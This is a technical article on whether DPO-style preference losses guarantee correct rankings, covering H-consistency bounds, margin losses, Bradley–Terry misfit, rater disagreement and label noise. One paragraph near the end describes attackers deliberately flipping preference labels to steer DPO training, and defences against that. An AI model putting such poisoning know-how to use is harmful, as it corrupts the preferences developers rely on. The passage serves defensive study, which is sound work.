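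The damage in this example is small, since the wrong order contradicts 25% of the votes and the right order contradicts 24%. The votes also do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, under which an answer that does better against X should usually beat one that does worse. A later paper, *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space*, argued that the negative result might not be conclusive because it depends on assumptions about the data.

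### Restricted classes and H-consistency

The favourable results for classification rely on choosing the best score gap for each input independently. A network cannot do that, because all its inputs share the same weights. Suppose a model scores answers by length alone, as w × (number of sentences), for any number w. There are three equally common pairs. The preferred answer is one sentence longer in two of them and five sentences shorter in the third. Any positive w ranks two pairs correctly and any negative w ranks one correctly, but the logistic loss is lowest at about w = −0.25, because the one large difference in length outweighs the two small ones. Minimising a calibrated loss exactly therefore gives a ranking error of 67%, when the same model class could have achieved 33%.

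Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed H-consistency bounds in 2022 to deal with restricted classes. Such a bound measures both kinds of excess against the best model in the class H, and it must hold for every model in H and every distribution:

excess ranking error + M ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + M_Φ)

Here Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. M is the minimizability gap for the ranking error, and M_Φ is the gap for the surrogate loss. A minimizability gap is the lowest loss that a single model in the class can reach on all the pairs together, minus the average of the lowest losses the class can reach on each pair separately, using a different model for each pair if necessary.

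In the length example, a large enough w of the right sign brings the loss on any one pair arbitrarily close to zero, but the best single model has an average loss of 0.63. The minimizability gap is therefore 0.63 for the logistic loss, and it is 33% for the ranking error. Both gaps are zero when H contains all functions. Otherwise they are generally positive, and according to *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024), they depend on H and the data and cannot be removed by training.

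An H-consistency bound can therefore be valid even when minimising the loss produces a poor ranking, as it does with the length model. Advocates of these bounds acknowledge this in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), which states that minimising the excess surrogate loss to zero cannot, in general, guarantee that the excess error also falls to zero.

A class can have a minimizability gap of zero and still perform badly. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes the gap from the approximation error, which is the best loss in the class minus the best loss of any function. The minimizability gap is never larger than the approximation error and is usually smaller. If the data consist of a single pair, the gap is always zero, because one model can do as well as the class can on that pair. This holds even if every model in the class does badly on that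 pair, which is the case Mohri and Zhong's proof uses.

### The proof of the negative result

The theorem makes three assumptions about the class. It contains the zero function, which gives every answer a score of 0. It is regular, meaning that for any pair and either label, some model in the class orders the pair correctly. It is also "equicontinuous" in Mohri and Zhong's own sense, which requires that for any positive number ε, there are a prompt and two different answers whose scores differ by less than ε in every model in the class. Standard equicontinuity is a stronger condition, which limits how fast all the functions can change around each point. Mohri and Zhong chose the weaker condition so that the negative result would cover more classes.

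The proof then goes as follows.

1. Choose a small ε and a pair of answers that no model in the class separates by more than ε. Let the data consist of this pair alone, and let everyone prefer the second answer. Both minimizability gaps are then zero.

2. By regularity, some model ranks the second answer first, so the lowest ranking error in the class is 0.

3. The zero function gives the two answers a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a win for the first, so its ranking error is 1.

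4. The surrogate loss of the zero function is Φ(0), and no model in the class can do better than Φ(ε). At β = 1 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.693 and 0.688 for the logistic loss, so the zero function's excess loss is at most 0.005.

5. If an H-consistency bound holds, then 1 ≤ Γ(Φ(0) − Φ(ε)). As ε shrinks, the number inside the brackets goes to zero, so a Γ that is continuous at zero must have Γ(0) ≥ 1. Since Γ never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere.

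A ranking error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative. The argument relies only on Φ being continuous and non-increasing, so it applies to the hinge and exponential losses as well as the logistic loss.

The result does not depend on how ties are treated. By regularity, the class also contains a model that ranks the wrong answer strictly first, and its loss is at most Φ(−ε), which is just as close to the best. The proof does require a model that only nearly minimises the loss. A model that exactly minimised the logistic loss on this pair would rank it correctly, since the loss falls whenever the gap moves in the right direction.

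In a summary for general readers, Mohri and Zhong describe models as able to "cheat" by making score differences vanishingly small. In the proof, though, the differences are small because the class allows nothing larger, not because training shrinks them. Their abstract also overstates the result by claiming that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The excess loss within the class approaches zero, but the loss itself stays near 0.69 for every model, including the one that ranks the pair correctly.

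It is debatable whether language models satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Mohri and Zhong argue that a language model is a continuous map and must therefore give near-synonyms almost equal scores. This is true of each model separately, but the theorem requires a single limit on the score gap for the whole class of models. If the class allows a model's scores to be multiplied by any positive constant, no such limit exists, because by regularity some model separates the pair at least slightly, and a rescaled copy separates it by as much as we like. The theorem therefore needs a constraint that bounds the scores, such as a cap on the size of the weights.

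In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved an earlier version for classes with capped weights. Their different remedy lets the model decline to rank two inputs within a chosen distance of each other, for a fixed penalty. For a linear model with weights capped at W and a threshold distance of t, their bound for the hinge loss multiplies the excess loss by 1/min(Wt, 1), because such a model can separate more distant inputs by up to Wt.

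Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, suggests that close pairs raised the ranking error only slightly. The error was 8.33% without abstention. With a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, the combined loss from errors and abstentions was 8.25% at one threshold and 8.54% at a wider one. The results at different penalties imply that the narrower threshold excluded about 7% of the pairs, and that the model had misranked roughly 11% of those, compared with 8% of the rest.

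### A hard margin

Mohri and Zhong's first remedy is to change the class. They consider classes in which every model separates every two answers to a prompt by at least γ, and in which some models reach a gap of exactly γ in either direction. For DPO's logistic loss they obtain

excess ranking error + M ≤ (1/(βγ)) · (excess loss + M_Φ)

The coefficient comes from comparing two losses. A model that misorders a pair must now do so by at least γ, so its loss is at least log(1 + e^(βγ)) on Mohri and Zhong's scale, where β is inside Φ. Another model in the class orders the pair correctly with a gap of γ and has a loss of log(1 + e^(−βγ)). These two values differ by exactly βγ. If raters disagree about the pair, the excess loss and the excess ranking error shrink in the same proportion, so their ratio does not change.

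At β = 0.1 and γ = 10, the coefficient is 1. With no minimizability gaps, an excess loss of 0.05 allows at most 5 percentage points of excess ranking error. At γ = 1, the coefficient is 10, and the same excess loss allows up to 50 points. Raising β has the same effect on the coefficient as raising γ, although Mohri and Zhong warn that a very large β can make gradients vanish.

They also admit that a neural network can rarely satisfy the condition. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, and its wording gradually changes from a child's question to a botanist's. The simpler of two answers is better for the child and worse for the botanist. If the gap between the answers' scores varies continuously with the prompt, it must pass through zero at some point, which violates the margin. The theorem therefore covers only models whose preferences never depend on the prompt and models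 whose scores can jump, such as decision trees or networks with rounded outputs.

A margin is also harder to satisfy when there are many possible answers. If the scores of 1,000 answers must all be at least 10 apart, the highest and lowest must differ by at least 9,990.

### A margin inside the loss

Mohri and Zhong's practical proposal leaves the class alone and shifts the loss to Φ(u − γ), the margin loss introduced at the start. The reasoning is again brief. A misranked pair has a gap u of zero or less, so its shifted loss is at least Φ(−γ). Dividing the shifted loss by Φ(−γ) gives a number that is at least 1 on every misranked pair and never negative on the others. The ranking error is therefore at most the average shifted loss divided by Φ(−γ). Written in terms of excesses, this becomes

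excess ranking error + M ≤ (excess shifted loss + M_Φγ)/Φ(−γ) + A_γ

M_Φγ is the minimizability gap of the shifted loss, and A_γ is the approximation gap, which measures how far the class falls short of the required margin. A_γ equals the average of the lowest shifted loss that the class can reach on each pair separately, divided by Φ(−γ), minus the average of the lowest ranking errors.

With β included in the score gap, the coefficient 1/Φ(−γ) for the logistic loss falls from 0.76 at a margin of 1 to 0.33 at a margin of 3, so each unit of excess loss allows less ranking error as the margin grows. Mohri and Zhong prove that no smaller coefficient works in all cases. For the exponential loss, a margin does not change this bound. Since e^(−(u − γ)) = e^γ · e^(−u), the margin multiplies every loss by the same constant, which cancels when we divide by Φ(−γ).

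A_γ can be zero or large. It is zero if the class can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores without limit, since any fixed margin can then be achieved. If no model can separate two answers by more than K, and γ is larger than K, then A_γ is at least Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), even when the class contains a model that makes no ranking errors.

This bound does not show that a margin is necessary. The same derivation works at γ = 0, where it gives a bound with a larger coefficient and a different approximation gap. The negative result also covers the shifted loss, because Φ(u − γ) is also a continuous function of u that never increases. The new inequality is possible because it includes an extra term, A_γ, which the negative result did not allow. Mohri and Zhong's claim of necessity therefore holds only for bounds without such a term.

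The shift extends to versions of RLHF that replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the reference model. By a further theorem, minimising the matching ranking loss leads to the same model as maximising the penalised reward, provided that people prefer A to B with probability exp(−Φ(r(A) − r(B))), where Φ is the loss function. This is the Bradley–Terry model for the logistic loss, but it isn't a valid preference model for the hinge loss, because the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to 0.74 rather than 1 when their rewards are equal.

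### Plain DPO on finite data

Mohri and Zhong also prove that plain DPO is consistent when the data contain a finite number of pairs, everyone agrees on each pair, the preferences do not contradict one another, and the class of networks meets two conditions. Some network in the class must give every preferred answer the higher logit (the raw number from which the model computes its probabilities), and the class must allow logits to be multiplied by any positive constant. Multiplying that network's logits by a growing constant then widens every gap in the right direction and brings the logistic loss towards zero, and a loss close enough to zero leaves no ranking errors.

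The finite-data theorem does not contradict the negative result, because the two concern different classes. The negative proof requires a sequence of ever-closer answers, which a finite set of pairs cannot contain, and free scaling removes the cap on scores. But Mohri and Zhong describe language models as equicontinuous when they criticise the standard loss, and as having unbounded logits when they explain why margin losses work well in practice. If logits are unbounded, the reasoning behind the finite-data theorem applies to the standard loss too. They also cite work showing that gradient descent tends towards a solution with the widest margin even without a margin in the loss.

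The finite-data theorem is limited because real raters disagree and because it covers only pairs in the data, not new ones. It also relies on the score gaps growing without bound, which in DPO means moving ever further from the reference model.

Mohri and Zhong have a more modest result for data with disagreement. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward function belongs to the class, the minimizability gap of the unshifted logistic loss is zero. The model that minimises the loss is then the true reward function, which orders every pair as the majority does.

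### Structure-aware DPO

The idea of requiring a margin comes from support vector machines (SVMs), which Cortes and Vapnik introduced in their present form in 1995. An SVM separates two classes of points with a boundary that is as far as possible from both. Its hinge loss requires a margin of 1, and training includes a penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, a model could meet any margin by scaling up its weights, as a language model with unbounded logits can. Herbrich and colleagues applied the method to ranking in 2000, and Joachims used it in 2002 to improve search engines from users' clicks. Mohri and Zhong point out that their shifted loss corresponds to an SVM's soft margin.

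From structured prediction, where the output is a whole sentence or a parse tree, they take the idea that the margin should vary. Tsochantaridis and colleagues trained SVMs for such outputs in 2005, with penalties that depended on how serious a mistake was. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models need something similar because a fixed margin forces a model to invent a difference between answers that mean the same. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) uses the loss

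loss = −log σ(u − τ · Δ(y, y′))

where u is DPO's score gap with β included, Δ is a distance between the two answers y and y′, and τ sets the overall size of the margins. Usually Δ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

At τ = 3.4, roughly the value in Mohri and Zhong's main experiments, an answer to the egg question that only rewords "seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a hard one" might have a similarity of 0.98 to it and a margin of 0.07. The answer "it depends how you like it" might have a similarity of 0.6 and a margin of 1.36. Starting from a tie, the gradient weight would be 0.52 for the first pair and 0.80 for the second. Plain DPO gives any tie a weight of 0.50.

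On near-synonyms, SA-DPO is almost the same as plain DPO. The negative result depends on these pairs, so the method applies almost no margin where the theory required one. This makes sense if the order of near-synonyms hardly matters, which was also the reasoning behind abstention. It makes less sense for "seven minutes" and "seventeen minutes", which may have very similar embeddings even though only one is a suitable time for boiling an egg. Structured SVMs avoid this problem when their distance measures how serious a mistake is. Mohri and Zhong mention an option closer to that, which is to set the margin in proportion to the difference between the scores that a trusted reward model gives the two answers. For code and exact formatting they suggest edit distance, which would again set a small margin where a one-character error breaks a program.

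The theorem for varying margins covers a weighted version of the SA-DPO loss that divides each pair's loss by Φ(−τΔ), but the SA-DPO formula has no such division. In the egg example, the weighting would count the near-synonyms more than twice as heavily as the distinct pair. Mohri and Zhong say the varying margin also avoids a coefficient that explodes when a dataset contains very similar answers. For the logistic loss, however, the coefficient 1/Φ(−γ) never exceeds 1.44, its value at a margin of zero.

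### Which loss to shift

The last part of the theory compares losses when a model cannot reach the margin. Mohri and Zhong define the margin-capacity profile as Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), where K is the largest gap the class can produce and γ is larger than K. The profile is the lower limit on A_γ given above, so a smaller one is better.

They compare the logistic loss with polynomial hinge losses, max(0, 1 − u)^k, whose profile is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. The table uses K = 2 and γ = 3, with β = 1 for the logistic loss.

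| Loss | Tie (u = 0) | Largest possible gap (u = 2) | Profile | Badly misranked pair (u = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.05 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 6.00 |
| Hinge (k = 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Squared hinge (k = 2) | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 49 |
| Cubic hinge (k = 3) | 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 343 |

If a model ranks every pair correctly with the largest possible gap, its true ranking error is zero, but the logistic loss guarantees only that the error is at most 43%. The cubic hinge guarantees at most 12.5%. A loss that is steeper on misranked pairs penalises a tie more heavily relative to a pair that falls slightly short of the margin. Mohri and Zhong conclude that the cubic hinge has the best guarantee for models of limited capacity, followed by the squared losses, in which they include IPO's, and then the logistic loss.

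The last column shows the drawback of that steepness. A badly misranked pair incurs about twice the loss of a tie under the logistic loss, but more than five times the loss of a tie under the cubic hinge, so a few wrong labels could dominate training. Some losses limit this influence by levelling off for badly misranked pairs. Mohri and Zhong prove that the profile of any such loss approaches 1 as the margin grows, whereas they say the profile of the polynomial hinges decays to zero. That claim is inconsistent with their own formula, (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k, which also approaches 1 when γ grows and K stays fixed. The ordering holds at a given margin, but it does not justify making the margin ever larger.

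For the logistic loss, they estimate the best margin as roughly K + (1/β) · log(ε/(βK)), where K is again the largest possible gap and ε is the excess loss. With β = 1, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, this gives a margin of about 15. Since they believe K is very large in modern language models, they recommend the largest margin at which training remains stable. The estimate is based only on the bound on ranking error and includes no penalty for distance from the reference model.

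## The view that the loss is sound and the errors come from the preference model and the data

Like Mohri and Zhong, Wills and colleagues start from the classical theory of surrogate losses, but they defend the logistic loss as it stands. They calculate separately how much error can come from the preference model, the size of the network and the number of comparisons. Other researchers have studied disagreement among raters, wrong labels, and limits on the language models that training can produce. Some of these problems can rank the worse answer first, while others only make a preference look stronger or weaker than it is.

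### What the logistic loss aims for

Suppose a share η of people prefer A to B. The log-odds of that preference are log(η/(1 − η)), or about 1 when η is 73%. The logistic loss, averaged over raters, is lowest when the score gap on each pair equals its log-odds.

1. The average loss at a gap of u is η · log(1 + e^(−u)) + (1 − η) · log(1 + e^u), and its slope is σ(u) − η.
2. The slope rises with u and is zero only where σ(u) = η, so the minimum is at u = log(η/(1 − η)).

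The log-odds are positive exactly when most people prefer A. A function that minimises the loss therefore has the right sign on every pair, except where people are evenly split, and reaches the highest possible contextual preference accuracy. Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency.

For functions that only come close to the minimum, the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues carries over to contextual preference accuracy:

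P* − P ≤ √2 · √(L − L*)

P is the function's contextual preference accuracy and L is its average logistic loss, while P* and L* are the best values any function can reach. Wills and colleagues do not claim that this calibration inequality is new.

The proof compares the true share η with the predicted share q = σ(u). The excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted splits of opinion, which is at least 2(η − q)². Ranking the pair wrongly lowers accuracy by |2η − 1|. Since q is then on the wrong side of 50%, that drop is at most 2|η − q|, and therefore at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. Averaging over pairs preserves the inequality.

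The inequality is nearly exact for some pairs. In the earlier example of a 73% preference, misranking the pair produces an excess loss of at least 0.11. At that loss, the inequality allows a drop of at most 47 percentage points, and the actual drop is 46 points, from 73% to 27%. Because the bound scales with the square root of the excess loss, training must cut the excess loss to a quarter to halve the bound on the shortfall.

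"Any function" includes functions that take both answers together as input, which could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. DPO and ordinary reward models give each answer a single score and subtract one score from the other, so they may be unable to attain L*. Mohri and Zhong's negative result instead concerns the excess within a class of models.

Wills and colleagues make no claims about the quality of generated answers. Contextual preference accuracy can improve while both answers in a pair become less likely.

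### Scores must add up

Score gaps must add up around any three answers, which was the source of the trouble in the ranking problem of Duchi and colleagues, but the log-odds of real preferences need not. To measure the mismatch, Wills and colleagues take the log-odds f around a triangle of answers:

curl = f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A)

The curl is zero if the log-odds are differences between scores. Conversely, if every triangle has zero curl, we can pick any fixed answer and use each answer's log-odds against it as its score. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore correct exactly when the curl is zero everywhere. Triangle-curl, written I below, is the average squared curl over prompts and over three answers drawn independently from the source of the training answers.

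Preferences can have a perfectly consistent order and still have curl. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer A to C. All three log-odds are 1, so the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the three pairs are equally common, the score model with the lowest logistic loss makes these predictions:

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Log-odds | Best score gap | Predicted share |
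|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 1 | 0.68 | 66% |
| B and C | 73% | 1 | 0.68 | 66% |
| A and C | 73% | 1 | 1.37 | 80% |

The model gets the order right even though its estimated strengths are wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition for this: a fitted gap keeps the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. Here the errors are at most 0.37 and the true gaps are 1, so the condition holds.

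With other numbers the order reverses, as it did in the example from Duchi and colleagues, even though all three pairs are equally common. Suppose 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. The majorities still give the order A, B, C, but the best score model puts B first and predicts that 61% prefer B to A. This happens because minimising the loss makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and A wins only 55% of its comparisons while B wins 70%. The true gap between A and B is 0.20, and the error is 0.64.

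### What capacity and data can remove

For any class of score functions, Wills and colleagues prove that

lowest excess loss in the class ≤ D/8 + I/24

D is the smallest mean squared difference between the class's score gaps and those of an ideal score, which is an answer's average log-odds against a random opponent. The constants come from the curvature of the logistic loss, which is at most 1/4, so a gap that is off by e adds at most e²/8 to the loss. Even the ideal score's gaps differ from the log-odds by I/3 in mean square, and dividing by 8 gives I/24.

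If the true shares and the model's predictions all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²I/6, whatever the size of the network.

Both bounds hold in the first example. If A, B and C are equally common, three random draws contain all three answers in 2 cases out of 9, so I is 0.22. The actual excess loss, counting draws of the same answer twice, is 0.0074, between the lower bound of 0.0015 at δ = 0.2 and the upper bound of 0.0093. Most of the slack in the lower bound comes from one step of the proof, which replaces δ(1 − δ) with δ². Without that step, the lower bound is 0.0059.

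Neither bound shows whether the order of a pair has reversed. The upper bound of 0.0093, under the calibration inequality, allows contextual preference accuracy to be up to 14 points below the best possible, although the model in this example ranks every pair correctly.

A larger network reduces D but has no effect on I, which depends only on people's preferences. Wills and colleagues show that a large enough standard ReLU network can make D as small as one likes, provided the ideal scores vary smoothly with the prompt and answer. Under the strongest smoothness assumption they consider, the bound on D shrinks roughly as (depth × width)^(−4/d), where d is the number of values describing the prompt and answer. At d = 100, halving the bound would require depth times width to grow by a factor of about 33 million. This is a worst-case rate, so actual networks may do much better.

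Their finite-sample theorem applies to a network that exactly minimises the loss on n pairs and whose scores lie within ±B. It adds two terms to the bound on excess loss. The first is eight times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of networks can fit random labels and can grow with the network's size. The second is 2M · √(log(2/α)/(2n)), where M = log(1 + e^(2B)) and α is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With B = 1, α = 5% and 100,000 pairs, the second term is 0.018, which alone allows a shortfall of 19 percentage points in accuracy. The theorem is therefore more useful for separating the sources of error than for predicting their size.

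Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the separation in a simulation with 16 items. They trained the same small network on comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model and on comparisons that did not, with both sets constructed to have the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with Bradley–Terry data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with the other data. The learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases, so most of the remaining difference came from the preference model.

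They also say that the Bradley–Terry model is correct if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. A dataset in which someone edits a bad answer to produce the good one violates that condition, which is a warning that its preferences may not fit the model.

More comparisons help most when they cover the differences that matter at test time. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. Training on UltraFeedback gave an accuracy of 82.2%. The two datasets that emphasise safety gave 74.0% and 74.8%, below the 78.4% from SHP, even though SHP produced smaller score gaps than either. SHP's pairs covered the relevant differences better, according to the paper's connectivity measure. Too little data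 or poor coverage can make a model rank two responses in the wrong order when the resulting error in their score gap exceeds the true gap.

### Language models that cannot represent the scores

Even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the language model may be unable to represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest rewards the model can represent. Closeness is weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so the result can depend heavily on which pairs developers collected.

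Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. Training can adjust only one number, θ, and the probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C. Raising A's probability above C's therefore lowers B's below C's.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βθ close to 1, the true gap between those two. At β = 5, this gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.27 and C 0.33. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.94, and the model now ranks A above B. RLHF with an accurate reward model would give θ the opposite sign and raise the expected reward to 1.04, using the same one-parameter language model.

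Gopalan and colleagues assume a large β for their general analysis, which treats the class as approximately linear near the reference model. This example does not need the approximation, because its score gaps are exactly proportional to θ at any β. The error depends on lopsided data. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ takes the wrong sign only when the A–C pair makes up more than about 65% of comparisons. With equal numbers of all three pairs, DPO moves in the right direction.

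A restricted class can thus reverse an order even with unlimited, clean data and perfect optimisation. Unlike triangle-curl, this error disappears if the class is large enough to contain the true rewards. A real language model has billions of parameters but shares them across all prompts, so the example does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, that adds two free variables per training pair to the score gap, with a penalty meant to confine them to the part of the reward that the language model cannot use. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This improvement is consistent with their diagnosis but doesn't show that the diagnosis explains it, since the free variables might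 also absorb labelling mistakes in individual pairs.

### Raters who disagree

Most preference datasets pool judgements from many people, and an average of several Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. Pooling can therefore create curl even if each person's preferences have none. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this harms the average user. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses A over B with probability σ(b · (utility of A − utility of B)), where b sets how consistently people choose the answer they like better.

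Pooling people's votes can favour the worse answer even when there are only two answers, although a score model can then fit any split of votes perfectly. Suppose b = 5, and 80% of people give A a utility of 0.2 and B a utility of 0, while the other 20% give A 0 and B 1. A wins about 59% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.16, against 0.20 for B. This happens because a vote does not show how much the voter cares. The fitted scores still agree with the majority, so this is not a ranking error as defined here, even though the favoured answer serves people worse on average.

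With three or more answers, pooling can also reverse the majority's order. When answers are drawn independently for comparison, the fitted rewards rank them by Borda score, the share of comparisons that each answer wins. As seen earlier, the fitted model matches each answer's average win rate. An answer with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its average win rate must also be higher.

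Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a severe case. The figures below are a small version of it, again with b = 5.

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A beats B in 71% of comparisons and has more than six times B's average utility. But if almost all the data consist of comparisons with C, B gets the higher reward, because B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C only 3.2% of the time. If the reference model almost never writes C and the KL penalty keeps C rare, the choice is between A and B, and RLHF favours B.

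A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Without a limit on KL, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least roughly b when b is large, and never more than the square of (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)), which is 6.4 at b = 5. With a limit on KL, it can grow exponentially in b. When there are many answers, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at b = 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no permitted alternative beats on average, matches that bound.

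These are worst cases over all possible populations. The exponential result also relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how large the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the reference model, which is a common way to collect data.

Pooled preferences can also form cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. Any set of scores must contradict at least one of these majorities or give its two answers a tie. The curl, which is the sum of the log-odds around the cycle, is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and the loss is lowest when all three answers have the same score.

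Dong and colleagues argue that representing the answers in more detail can make matters worse. They split the excess loss into an embedding loss, from answers that the reward model cannot distinguish, and an agreement cost, from preferences that no scores can match. More detail lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing cycles in the preferences.

In their own example, however, the two effects cancel. A representation that merges the first and third answers hides the cycle, because the merged answer beats the second half the time. Its lowest excess loss is 0.057 per pair of different answers, the same as when the representation separates all three. More generally, a richer representation that contains the coarser one cannot raise the lowest attainable loss, because a reward model can ignore the extra detail. In experiments on data including joke ratings and sushi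 rankings, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. Imperfect fitting is a likelier explanation than the trade-off alone.

### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes weaken the recorded preference without reversing it on any single pair. If raters or software flip each label with probability ε, the share recorded as preferring A changes from η to (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η), which stays on the same side of 50% as η whenever ε is below 50%. At a flip rate of 20%, a 73% preference appears as 64%.

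The noise creates some curl because it shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Log-odds of 1, 1 and 2 have no curl, but after 20% of labels flip they become 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99, with a curl of 0.15. If the clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and answers are drawn independently for comparison, the fitted order stays the same. The better of two answers still wins more often against every opponent than the worse one does, so it keeps the higher Borda score. With a finite dataset, however, weaker preferences are easier to misrank by chance.

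*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss for a known flip rate. In the notation used here, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · Φ(u) − ε · Φ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The paper's error bound grows by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, or about 1.7 at 20% and 5 at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. On a single recorded pair, the corrected loss has no lower limit. At ε = 0.2 its slope approaches −1/3 as the gap grows, so it keeps pushing the answers apart where the ordinary logistic loss has almost stopped.

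Experiments differ on how much randomly flipped labels hurt plain DPO. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered plain DPO's win rate on a planning dataset only from 83.0% to 79.6%. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that plain DPO was highly sensitive to flips of up to 30% on a safety dataset, and that existing corrections slowed the decline without preventing it. The two experiments used different data and measures, so they do not give a general figure.

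Deliberate flips are more dangerous because an attacker can concentrate them. If 73% of the labels on a pair favour A, flipping just over 23% of all the labels on that pair gives B the majority, and a model that correctly fits those labels under the logistic loss then ranks B above A. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study attacks that steer DPO towards a model of the attacker's choosing. They use a simplified, log-linear version of DPO in which flipping a label shifts the gradient by an amount that stays constant during training. One of their defences removes the K pairs with the greatest influence, and another smoothly reduces the weight of those pairs. They prove limits on how far up to K flips can move the trained model, including the bias that the defence introduces by discarding or discounting genuine preferences.

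## Does adding a margin repair the guarantee?

Mohri and Zhong prove that a low excess loss guarantees nothing about ranking error, whereas Wills and colleagues prove that it provides a strong guarantee. Both proofs are correct because they subtract different baselines from the loss. Adding a margin does not solve the problem, since the bound is just as uninformative on the pair where the standard loss fails. The examples below appear in neither paper, but their figures follow from the papers' formulas at β = 1.

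### Loss and excess loss

The simplest guarantee for the logistic loss involves no excess at all. A misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, and no pair has a negative loss. It follows that

ranking error ≤ average loss / log 2

If the average loss is 0.05, at most 7.2% of pairs are misranked, and if it is 0.01, at most 1.4% are. On a set of n pairs, an average loss below 0.693/n means that no pair is misranked. For 100 pairs, that threshold is 0.0069.

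This inequality holds for every model and every set of pairs, even without a margin, so a loss near zero guarantees few ranking errors. The zero function in Mohri and Zhong's proof has the same loss as a DPO model before training, and a developer watching the training curve would see that it had learned nothing. Its loss looks good only when compared with the loss of the best model in its class, which a developer seldom knows.

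The inequality is weak when raters disagree. For the pair on which 73% prefer A, the lowest possible loss is 0.58. Even at that loss, the inequality allows an error rate of up to 84%, although the lowest possible rate is 27%. Subtracting a baseline removes this unavoidable part of the loss, and the two theories differ in which baseline they subtract.

### One pair, two baselines

Everyone prefers the second answer in the pair from the negative proof. Suppose no model in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. Functions without that cap can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so a model's excess loss, measured against the lowest loss they can approach, equals its loss.

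| Model | Lead of the preferred answer | Loss | Excess over best in class | Excess over any function | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in class | 0.01 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.688 | 0 |
| Zero function | 0 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Worst in class | −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 0.698 | 1 |

The zero function is almost optimal within the class, which is the point of the negative proof. Its excess loss relative to the best of all functions is 0.693, so the calibration inequality allows an accuracy shortfall of up to √(2 × 0.693), or 1.18. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 1, so the inequality holds for this model but puts no useful limit on the shortfall.

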